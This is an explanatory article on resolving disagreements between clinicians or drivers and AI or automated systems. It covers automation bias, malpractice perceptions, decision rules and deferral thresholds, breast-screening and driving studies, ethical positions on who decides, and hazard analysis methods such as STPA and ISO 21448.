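| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |

Jurors judged the same mistake by a radiologist more harshly when an AI had got the answer right. Information about the AI's errors made them more lenient.

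The same research group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected mock jurors' decisions. In both versions of the new case, the AI correctly flagged a bleed, but the radiologist still saw none. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag. When the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI, 74 of 140 (53%) did. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, one of the researchers argues that radiologists have strong reasons not to contradict AI, and that this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

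The pressure to follow an AI's advice depends on what the AI recommends. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) presented an invented case about a chemotherapy dose to American and German adults and to German physicians. The patient was harmed in every version. When the AI recommended the standard dose, American participants rated the doctor's decision 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness if the doctor accepted the advice and 4.74 if the doctor rejected it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 5.03, which the researchers treated as equivalent. The two German groups also judged rejection more harshly than acceptance only when the AI had recommended the standard dose.

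These experiments measured the opinions of people who read a short description, without hearing witnesses or deliberating as a jury would. They did not measure what clinicians do. But if clinicians expect such judgements, they are under pressure to order follow-up scans, because a missed bleed is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit than an unnecessary scan. Fear of blame would then raise the adoption rate for correct advice and lower the resistance rate for wrong advice.

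### How well the usual remedies work

Explanations are the most thoroughly tested remedy, with mixed results. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

The CORA experiment suggests that this can happen when a cited passage about the right disease looks like proof of the answer but doesn't establish it. Physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time when they judged that at least one citation supported the system's answer, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But they resisted wrong advice in only 35% of decisions (8 of 23) when they thought a citation supported it, compared with 92% (23 of 25) when they thought none did.

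These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which citations looked convincing. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had persuaded them. Still, clinicians may not catch a system's errors even when it shows its sources.

Training alone has not solved the problem either. The physicians in Pakistan followed flawed recommendations despite their 20-hour course, although the study had no untrained group to show whether they would have done worse without it. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists 50 example cases with the AI's output and explained how well it performed, but the radiologists still gave its predictions too little weight. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*,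 however, cites recent work in which language models may have helped more when physicians also received training.

A general warning about errors gives clinicians little to act on. Küper and colleagues told their dermatologists at the start that the AI was 80% accurate. They could infer from this that about five of the 24 recommendations would be wrong, but not which ones.

Warnings about individual cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and three of its recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating averaged scores from three other language models. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher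 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than errors a model makes by itself. Language models tend to make the same diagnostic errors, so the light could turn green beside a wrong diagnosis and make the physician less likely to resist it.

Another common proposal is for clinicians to commit to a judgement before they see the advice. The dermatologists and the CORA users all did this, but the dermatologists still rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them, and the CORA users gave up about a third of the right answers that the system wrongly contradicted. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so committing first may have helped somewhat. In one version of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 35 radiologists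 assessed the X-rays without the AI before using it, and the researchers found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality.

Recording a judgement before seeing the system's output also gives a hospital the data it needs to calculate adoption and resistance rates, and mock jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who had done it. But it takes time, because someone has to read the scan twice. Clinicians using a chatbot should keep their first judgement out of the conversation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that the model may repeat that judgement as though it were an independent conclusion.

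## Rules for deciding whose reading prevails

Clinicians left to their own judgement often reject correct advice and sometimes accept wrong advice. A fixed rule could do better if it reflected how likely the patient is to have the disease when two readings conflict. That likelihood depends on how common the disease is and how often each reader misses it or reports it when it is absent.

### The chance of disease when two readings conflict

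Suppose 200,000 people attend screening for a disease that 1% of them have. A machine has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and a human reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. Suppose their errors are also independent, so the reader is no more likely to miss a case when the machine has missed it.

| Who flags the person | With the disease | Without it | Chance of disease |
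|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,440 | 297 | 83% |
| Only the machine | 360 | 9,603 | 3.6% |
| Only the reader | 160 | 5,643 | 2.8% |
| Neither | 40 | 182,457 | 0.02% |

The machine detects 1,800 of the 2,000 people with the disease. The reader misses a fifth of those, so 360 are flagged only by the machine. The machine also flags 9,900 healthy people, and the reader clears 9,603 of them. Someone flagged only by the machine therefore has a 360 in 9,963 chance of having the disease, or about 3.6%.

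Disputed flags are wrong more than 96% of the time, whether the human or the machine raises them. A hospital that aimed only to maximize its share of correct decisions would dismiss them all and miss 520 more people with the disease.

Overall, 21% of the reader's flags are correct, compared with 15% of the machine's. But when the two disagree, the machine's flag is more likely to be correct than the reader's, because the machine seldom misses the disease and a negative result from it is strong evidence against the reader's suspicion. This ranking is sensitive to the machine's specificity. If that were 90%, the chance of disease would be 1.8% when only the machine flagged someone and 2.9% when only the reader did.

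### How costs and shared errors change the choice

Following up a disputed flag is worthwhile if the expected harm of ignoring it exceeds the expected harm of acting on it:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

Here p is the chance of disease, M is the harm of a miss and F is the harm of a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should follow up whenever p exceeds 2.0%, so both kinds of conflict qualify. If a miss is 30 times as bad, the cut-off is 3.2% and only the machine's disputed flags qualify. At 20 times, the cut-off is 4.8% and neither kind qualifies.

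With these error rates, no ratio of harms would justify following up the reader's disputed flags while ignoring the machine's. But a hospital that always lets the reader's original judgement stand does this. A reader who looked again after seeing the machine's flag might do better.

Shared errors can change these decisions. Suppose the machine and the reader both miss 120 of the people with the disease instead of 40. The chance of disease falls to 2.8% when only the machine flags someone and 1.4% when only the reader does, so at a ratio of 50 the reader's disputed flags no longer merit follow-up. Shared false alarms raise the chance of disease among disputed flags because they take healthy people out of that group. Suppose misses are independent again, but the machine also raises half of the reader's false alarms. Both kinds of disputed flag would then be right about 5% of the time, but flags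 raised by both would be right only 33% of the time instead of 83%. Error consistency combines misses and false alarms in one number, so a hospital choosing a rule would need to measure shared misses and shared false alarms separately.

With independent errors, the simplest rules would produce these results:

| Rule | People with the disease found, of 2,000 | Healthy people recalled | Extra readings |
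|---|---|---|---|
| The human always decides | 1,600 | 5,940 | None |
| The cautious reading wins, so either flag leads to recall | 1,960 | 15,543 | None |
| A third reader settles conflicts | 1,856 | 754 | 15,766 |

Arbitration looks far better than the alternatives in the table, but the comparison assumes that the third reader is as accurate on disputed cases as on ordinary ones. Disputed cases are probably harder, and a third reader trained like the first may make the same mistakes.

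### Handing uncertain cases to a person

A system can also decide the cases in which it is confident and leave the rest to a person, an arrangement known as deferral. In terms of expected harm, it should hand over a case when:

min(p × M, (1 − p) × F) > H + c

The left side is the expected harm if the system takes its own best action, which could be a miss if it clears the patient or a false alarm if it recalls them. On the right, H is the expected harm from the person's errors on such a case, and c is the cost of the person's time.

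In this example, a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, a miss as 50 and the reader's time as 0.1, and the reader's error rates don't depend on the system's score. If the system puts the chance of disease at 1%, its best action has an expected harm of 0.5. The reader's expected harm, including time, is 0.23, so the system should hand over the case. At 0.1%, the system's expected harm is 0.05 and the reader's is 0.14, so the system should clear the patient itself. At 90%, it should recall the patient without asking the reader, who would miss a fifth of such cases. The formula therefore gives two thresholds, and a person decides the cases between them.

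Deferral fails when the system is confidently wrong, because it then doesn't pass the case to a person. But a system can be less accurate than radiologists overall and still be useful. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* describes a simulation on mammograms from 4,463 screen-detected cancers and 100,055 normal examinations. Alone, the AI had a sensitivity 2.6 percentage points below a radiologist's and a specificity 2.0 points below. When the AI decided only the cases in which it was confident and radiologists read the rest, sensitivity was 2.6 points higher than a radiologist's alone and specificity was 1.0 point higher. The AI decided 63% of the examinations without a radiologist.

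### The German safety net

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, tested a more cautious version of this idea in the PRAIM study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists still read every examination. The software tagged examinations with very low scores as normal. For those with very high scores, it showed a "safety net" alert only after the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion. Radiologists therefore made their first reading independently of the alert and kept the final decision.

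Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The opposite conflict arose when the software tagged an examination normal but radiologists referred it to a consensus conference, where the two readers meet with a senior radiologist. This happened with 8,032 examinations and led to 1,905 recalls but only 20 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of the recalls that followed an accepted alert found cancer, compared with 1% of the recalls that went against a "normal" tag. The software could alert only on the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations, so an ordinary positive from it would be much weaker evidence.

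Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, because two radiologists read each examination and the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Sixty-one of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth that is confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous.

Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody knew at publication how many of those women had cancer. The radiologists may have missed more cancers by rejecting some of these alerts and spared women unnecessary tests by rejecting others.

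After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, and the AI group had slightly fewer recalls. The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and some used it for examinations already tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest. The adjustment was meant to correct for this.

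### What happens when people arbitrate

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and an arbitration process settles their disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of replacing the second reader with Google's AI. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, and 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that needed it. The women had been followed for 39 months, so the researchers could also count cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one.

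Replacing the second reader halved the number of ordinary readings but increased arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase depended heavily on local rules. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall.

Final accuracy was about the same with the AI as with two human readers. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. Sensitivity looks low because it counts cancers that nobody found at the original screening, many of which the AI had flagged. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, but only 9% were still marked for recall after arbitration.

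If the more cautious reading had always prevailed in this study, every woman flagged by either the AI or the first reader would have been recalled. That would have meant recalling about 473 of the 723 women with cancer and about 5,300 women without it. Arbitration reduced these numbers to about 356 and 1,400, avoiding roughly 33 unnecessary recalls for each cancer it dismissed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, and on how much the women whose cancers were dismissed would have gained from earlier treatment.

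Arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases in which it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. Experts had recorded the cancer's position in 84 of these cases. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them, the cancer along with other places in 20, and only the cancer in 24. An arbitrator who rejects a mark on healthy tissue has read that spot correctly, even if there is a cancer elsewhere in the breast. Warren and colleagues suggest that better explanations from the AI could lead to earlier detection. They might help in the 24 cases, but in the 36 they would direct attention to the wrong place.

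Simulations can miss these effects. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same version of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. In its simulation, replacing the second reader with AI increased cancer detection by 17.7%. In Warren and colleagues' study, where people did the arbitration, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* also warns that retrospective simulations may underestimate how much arbitration AI will create.

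Arbitration can be quick. In the British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI served as an additional reader and sent 1,345 cases to senior readers. They dealt with about 90% of these at least as quickly as with a routine mammogram, often after comparing the new images with earlier ones. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. With a higher threshold, the AI would have sent them 896 cases and still flagged 10 of the 11 cancers.

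### Comparing two machines

Designers can also have two machines check each other and call a person only when their answers differ. Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, tested this first on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Two image-recognition networks gave different top answers for 23.3% of the test images. If a person labelled every disputed image correctly, as the researchers assumed, the share of images whose correct label was missing from the top five answers would fall from 8.0% to 2.8%. Having the person label the same number of randomly chosen images, also without error, would reduce it only to 6.2%, so disagreement was a useful sign of difficulty.

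The remaining 2.8% are images on which both networks gave the same top answer and the main network's top five answers were all wrong. Even an infallible person could not correct these errors, because the rule does not send those images to a person. Networks often make the same errors, so a second network is a limited safeguard.

Fridman and colleagues compared the steering of Tesla's first-generation Autopilot with that of a network they had trained on 420 hours of driving. When the two steering angles differed enough over one second, their software predicted that the driver or the car would disengage Autopilot within five seconds. The software was right for 90.4% of the periods tested.

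That figure comes from a test set split evenly between periods around disengagements and periods of ordinary driving, but ordinary driving is much more common on the road. The data contained 6,500 disengagements, and the six seconds the researchers counted around each make up about 2.6% of the 420 hours. If the error rate is the same for both kinds of period, only about one warning in five would precede a disengagement. Drivers might soon ignore such warnings, as clinicians do with excessive alerts. A disengagement also doesn't prove that Autopilot had made a mistake.

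Fridman and colleagues built a version of their system that ran in a Tesla and warned the driver on a large screen. In the original abstract, they claimed that disagreement was enough to improve accuracy "arbitrarily", given human supervision. They dropped that word in a later version of the paper and claimed only an improvement.

### Controlling false confirmation

These rules apply only when two readings conflict, so they offer no protection when a person and a machine agree on something false. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) addresses this problem in gallbladder surgery. Before clipping and cutting, surgeons should expose the anatomy clearly enough to avoid mistaking the bile duct for another structure. Software could analyze the video and either confirm that the surgeon has achieved this "critical view of safety" or prompt the surgeon to check again. A false confirmation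 is dangerous because it reinforces the surgeon's mistake.

Three experts from a pool of twenty judged each video. Xiang and colleagues call a video disputed if two experts found the view insufficient and one found it sufficient. The usual method sets the software's threshold to allow false confirmations in, say, 10% of all insufficient videos on average. On 300 test videos, this method falsely confirmed 25 of the 238 insufficient videos, close to the target. But it confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed videos (21%), compared with 17 of the 199 that no expert found sufficient (9%).

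Software that has learned to judge videos as experts do gives higher scores to those that some experts would pass, so its errors are concentrated among them. The researchers compare rules with the same average rate of false confirmation and prove, under their model of how experts vote, that the rule that confirms the largest number of good views also confirms the largest number of disputed ones. Improving the software's accuracy can therefore make it less safe on disputed videos.

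Their remedy is to limit false confirmations separately in each important group, including disputed videos and videos from particular countries and equipment makers. They also limit confirmations that come before the view is visible. For each candidate threshold τ, the method counts the errors N in a group of n calibration videos and requires:

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ N) ≤ δ

A threshold passes the test if, were the true error rate as high as the limit α, the probability of seeing as few errors as were observed would be at most δ. The method chooses the most permissive threshold that passes for every group. With α and δ both at 0.1, each group needs at least 22 calibration videos, because even zero errors in a smaller group could too easily be luck. The same threshold applies to all groups, so the software doesn't need to determine during surgery whether experts would dispute the video.

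The stricter rule confirmed only 2 of the 39 disputed videos, but it also confirmed 10% of the sufficient views in time, down from about 35%. Of its 15 confirmations, 7 were still wrong. With so few disputed videos, the true error rate among them could be as high as 15%. No surgeon used the system, so the study doesn't show whether rare confirmations would help or whether surgeons would tire of being asked to check again.

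### When there is no time to ask anyone

Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations that triggered the safety net. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about three kilometres in that time. A third reader, a panel or a remote worker can therefore seldom settle a conflict on the road before the car reaches the obstacle, so designers have to build the decision into the car in advance.

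In Tempe, Uber's system suppressed braking for one second, in effect to allow time for another judgement by the software or the operator. The delay took up most of the 1.2 seconds left before the collision. Warning the driver when two machines disagree also leaves too little time to respond if the disagreement appears late.

The remaining rules are mostly about braking. The simplest is to act on the more cautious reading, so that the car slows if either the driver or the software detects a hazard. The inequality for disputed medical flags applies here too, with a collision as the miss and unnecessary braking as the false alarm. But a car has more than two options, and the harm of a false alarm depends on how hard the car brakes. It can therefore slow gently on weak evidence and brake hard only on strong evidence.

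Suppose a car at 30 metres per second needs one more second to confirm an obstacle, and can then brake at 7 metres per second squared. If it holds its speed while checking, it needs about 94 metres to stop. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared while checking, it needs about 85 metres. The nine metres saved could prevent a collision, and if the obstacle turns out to be a shadow, the car has slowed by only 2 metres per second.

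An automated driving system that cannot resolve a conflict may also make a minimal-risk stop, halting the car where it is least likely to cause or suffer a crash. Stopping is not always safe, since both BlueCruise crashes involved cars that had stopped in traffic lanes. The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian because its software moved it toward a better stopping place. The rule therefore has to specify when the car must stay where it is, for example after any collision that might have involved a person.

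Once the car has stopped, there is time to consult someone, but it still matters whose reading prevails. In Austin, a worker's mistaken "No" overrode the car's more cautious course. A rule favoring the more cautious reading would have kept the car waiting for the school bus.

### Who should have the last word in medicine

We can use the probability and harm of each error to find the rule that causes the least expected harm, but not to settle who must justify a decision or who is to blame if it's wrong. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, approach this by separating conflicts by cause. They call an error by the doctor a mistake and an error by the system a malfunction. In both cases, the reading without the error should prevail. They use "disagreement" for conflicts in which both sides have sound evidence for incompatible conclusions, or both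 are wrong.

They call a disagreement "meaningful" only if the doctor can understand how the system might have reached its diagnosis. In one of their examples, a doctor finds no breast cancer but a system reports an early stage of the disease. The doctor can see how the evidence might support that conclusion and isn't certain enough to dismiss it. If the system offers nothing the doctor can interpret as an assessment of evidence, the disagreement is merely apparent.

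Kempt and colleagues worry that AI will shift the burden of proof onto doctors. Doctors who must defend every disagreement with a system may stop proposing rare diagnoses, or wait for the system's answer and adopt it. They therefore give the doctor the final decision and a "prerogative to be wrong", because a system cannot take responsibility. But a doctor who rejects a reasonable diagnosis from the system must still explain why, as they would when rejecting a colleague's second opinion. Kempt and colleagues treat this as an ethical duty to consider the evidence, not as an admission that the system knows better. They also suggest that a doctor who consulted a system, agreed with it and was wrong remains responsible but may deserve less blame.

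This is a reasonable account of what doctors owe their patients, but it is hard to apply during a conflict because the doctor usually cannot tell whether the cause is a mistake, a malfunction or a real disagreement. The prerogative may also give little protection in court, since mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a bleed more harshly when an AI had found it.

Other ethicists have proposed simpler rules. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, review three:

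- **Deference.** Grote and Berens argue that deferring can seem reasonable when the system has learned from the opinions of many experts. Bjerring and Busch hold that a doctor who meets their obligations as a knower will follow a superior system, but fear that this would undermine patient-centred care.
- **Overruling.** The European Union's AI Act and guidance from the World Health Organization require that people be able to override a system.
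- **A second opinion.** In a separate paper, Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a conflict between a doctor and a diagnostic system requires another doctor's opinion.

Pozzi and colleagues test these rules on an invented case in which a 75-year-old with a history of internal bleeding has a small clot in the lung. A well-validated system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor, Dr Parker, prefers close monitoring without treatment. If Parker defers to the system, what Parker learned from examining the patient, who is stable and afraid of bleeding, is ignored. If Parker can overrule the system, Parker still has to decide when to do so, and might reject good advice. Consulting a second doctor might cause a dangerous delay or lead to a recommendation for a third treatment.

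They propose identifying the source of the conflict before responding. The two sides may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or value the possible outcomes differently. Parker could gather more evidence, repeat a test, refer the patient, or choose a short course of blood thinners, which partly follows the system's advice. Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard protocol for all disagreements and argue that a lasting disagreement can be useful because it signals uncertainty and encourages caution.

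Their case suits this proposal unusually well because Parker and the system agree that there is a clot and differ only over treatment, where a compromise is possible. A screening programme must either recall a woman or not, and one that faces thousands of conflicts a year needs a protocol for most of them. The proposal is more persuasive for complex decisions about individual patients than for screening.

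Jongsma and Sand had already objected to the rule of disagreement in 2022. They argued that it is unjustified to demand a second opinion only when a doctor and a system differ, because the two can agree and both be wrong. The screening example gives Kempt and Nagel's rule good support. Of the 15,766 people with conflicting readings, 520 have the disease, compared with 40 of the 182,497 whom both readers clear, so a second opinion is far more likely to find disease when the readings conflict. The objection becomes stronger as shared errors increase, and it is strongest for a system that has learned from the same doctors it is supposed to check.

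None of these positions settles what to tell the patient. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, leave open whether doctors should disclose the conflict and how much the patient's preferences should count. The case for disclosure is strong when the choice depends on the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm. Dr Parker's patient may fear another bleed more than a larger clot, which neither the doctor nor the system can determine without asking.

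## Hazard analysis and safety arguments for conflicting readings

A rule about whose reading prevails helps only in conflicts that its designers foresaw. Hazard analysis is the search for dangerous situations while engineers can still change the design. A safety case is an argument, based on the results and other evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers developed both practices for machines whose parts break, and have had to adapt them to systems in which every part works but the person and the machine read the situation differently.

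### Why checking for broken parts is not enough

In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that such methods suit older electromechanical machines but miss accidents in which parts interact dangerously even though each meets its specifications.

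One of their examples is a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that register weight on the wheels did not activate. The software in effect treated the plane as airborne, so the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, stayed shut. The pilots knew they had landed and expected the reversers to deploy as usual, so they quickly applied high engine power. This pushed the plane forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

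Multiplying failure rates can understate how often the software and the driver both fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car's software misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000 and an attentive driver misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss one in 100,000. But a driver who has come to rely on the car may be looking elsewhere half the time when the software fails. Both then miss one in 2,000, which is 50 times as many.

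### Analysing a stationary car with STPA

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangerous interactions as well as failures. Analysts treat both people and software as controllers, each acting on a process model. To illustrate the four steps, suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) on a motorway at night, with a stationary car ahead in its lane.

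The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, which here are injury or death and damage to vehicles. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The two hazards in this example are that the car gets too close to an obstacle to stop and that it slows sharply when its lane is clear. Radar failure and driver distraction are causes of hazards, so the analysts leave them off the list. The analysts then invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the car must always be able to stop before an obstacle in its lane".

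Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of what each controller controls and the feedback it receives. The driver switches the automation on and sets its speed, but can also bypass it by braking or steering. The automation controls the same brakes and steering. It gets feedback about the road from cameras and radar, and about the driver from a cabin camera. The driver gets feedback through the windscreen and from the car's display and alerts. If the diagram has no arrow showing the automation's reading of the road reaching the driver, the analysts have already found a problem.

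In the third step, they examine how each control action could cause a hazard. According to Leveson and Thomas, there are only four ways.

| How braking can be unsafe | Automation | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Does not brake for a stationary car within stopping distance | Does not brake for that car when the automation is not slowing |
| Given when dangerous | Brakes hard in a clear lane with traffic close behind | Does the same |
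| Badly timed | Starts braking too late to stop | Starts braking too late to stop |
| Wrong duration | Releases the brakes while still closing on the stationary car | Does the same |

Each entry must describe the true situation, not the controller's reading of it. "Does not brake because it registers an empty lane" would break this rule because it gives a cause. The rule is useful for studying disagreements because it requires analysts to record what is on the road before they record anyone's reading of it.

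In the last step, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could come about, including cases in which a controller gives the right command and the car does not carry it out. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) recommends doing this by listing the variables in each controller's process model. The paper applies the method to fully automated vehicles, but it also works for a driver. The variables might be whether the lane is occupied, whether the object ahead is moving, and whether the automation will brake. With three yes-or-no variables, each controller's model has eight possible states. The driver's and the automation's models can therefore combine in 64 ways, and in 56 of these they differ on at least one variable. The analysts then look for the combinations that lead to an unsafe action.

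| Automation's picture | Driver's picture | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Lane empty, because the software discarded the radar echo | None, because the driver is looking at a phone | Limit speed so that the car can stop within the distance at which it reliably detects stationary cars |
| Stationary car ahead, but cruise control does not brake for one at this speed | Stationary car ahead, and the automation will brake | Brake for stationary cars at every speed the feature allows, or lower its top speed |
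| Possible obstacle, with low confidence | Moving car, after a very short glance | Slow gently and alert the driver at least 124 metres from the obstacle |
| Driver attentive | Out of date, after repeated short glances | Restart the inattention timer only after two seconds of looking at the road |
| Lane clear | Stationary car ahead, so the driver brakes | Do not speed up again until the driver switches the automation back on |

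The row about cruise control describes a design like Ford's BlueCruise. In that row, neither controller has misread the road, so a better detector would not help.

The 124 metres allow two seconds for the driver to respond (60 metres) and braking at 7 metres per second squared (64 metres). The speed limit depends on how hard the designers let the car brake. Suppose the software reliably detects stationary cars at 80 metres and takes half a second to start braking. If the car brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it can travel no faster than about 20 metres per second (46 mph). If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it could travel at 30 metres per second, but it would have no margin and would brake hard for every false alarm. Analysts would have to check that choice against the hazard of slowing sharply in a clear lane.

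### Objections to STPA

STPA does not assign probabilities to these scenarios, so it gives a company with 200 of them little help in deciding which to fix first. Leveson and Thomas reply that probabilities require random failures, and that software and people do not fail randomly. They rank results by the seriousness of the loss instead. Their argument is a fair objection to invented failure rates, but a manufacturer still has to compare the danger of missed cars with that of phantom braking, which requires knowing how often each happens.

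Critics also say that STPA offers too little guidance. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) reports this criticism and treats STPA as one of many ways to search for hazards. It also describes one response, SAE J3187, which recommends how to apply STPA to vehicles, with a low-speed automated vehicle as a case study. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) mentions another, a more formal way to search for unsafe actions that leaves less room for interpretation. Even so, two teams can draw different diagrams of the same car. The four categories may be complete, but analysts still have to think of specific situations, such as the stationary car, themselves.

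Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson invented the method and Thomas is a leading proponent, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the data. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis* offers some outside support on cost, citing work by Kawabe and Yanagisawa, who analysed how people interact with a four-wheel-drive system and found STPA much faster than the alternatives.

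### Following two decision loops

An STPA diagram shows what information the driver and the automation exchange, but it shows little about how fast they exchange it or whether the driver can make sense of it. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (December 2025), Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, three engineers at the company Synoptix, propose a method that concentrates on speed and the driver's understanding. It gives the person and the machine separate decision loops, each with four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. A car's software may complete its loop in a tenth of a second, while the driver takes a second or more.

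Analysts draw the loops side by side and mark every point where information passes between them. At each point, they adapt a general list of failures to the application and trace each failure to its causes and effects. Some failures involve the user, who may ignore the output altogether or rely on it where the designers did not intend. Analysts also ask how accurate the output is, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether it changes when the input is the same or nearly the same, whether it conveys uncertainty, and how well it performs at the limits of the conditions the system was built for.

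In their invented example, an AI recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. The recommendation may keep changing, or the controller may not understand it in time. After a few such experiences, the controller might start ignoring the AI or following it without understanding why. An accuracy test would miss both problems, because the recommended order could be correct every time. In the motorway example, the same questions would reveal the problem with a display on which the stationary car flickers ten times a second, too fast for the driver to use.

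The method can miss the most dangerous conflict in this example, in which the software fails to detect the stationary car and sends the driver nothing. An analyst who looks only at the messages between the loops then has nothing to examine. To catch the conflict, the analyst has to treat a blank display as a message that the lane is clear. Larwood and colleagues present their list as a starting point and offer no fixed procedure for the tracing. They have not tested whether the method finds hazards that STPA misses.

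### ISO 21448 and the standards around it

Car makers divide these problems between several standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. It assumes the intended function is safe. A radar that loses power falls under ISO 26262, but a working radar whose software discards the echo from a stopped car does not.

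ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers that case. ISO (2022) defines a functional insufficiency as either a gap in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or a limit on technical performance, such as a sensor's short range. An insufficiency can cause harm only once a triggering condition activates it. In one ISO example, emergency braking software mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the software's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle.

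The standard also covers direct and indirect forms of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Direct misuse helps cause the car's dangerous behaviour, as when a driver uses a highway feature in a city and the car runs a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes that behaviour harder to correct, as when a driver falls asleep with a hands-free Level 2 system on. ISO describes how a Level 2 car can cause harm despite having a driver-monitoring camera. Something on the road triggers a weakness in the car's perception while the driver is not paying attention, and something in the cabin triggers a weakness in the camera that should have detected the inattention. In the BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia, a phone held above the steering wheel could have been the trigger in the cabin.

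ISO 21448 covers many of the causes of disagreement between people and cars. It lists "divergent human expectations" among the possible sources of dangerous behaviour, and it covers remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions. Under the standard, engineers have to look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, change the design or restrict the system's use, test known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and monitor the system after release.

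The ISO standard does not specify how much risk is acceptable. It defines unreasonable risk in terms of "valid societal moral concepts", and the developer has to turn this into a criterion, for example by using accident statistics. A company could decide that cruise control may ignore stopped cars because the driver will brake. The standard would require the company to consider inattentive drivers, but the decision would still rest on the company's estimate of how many there are.

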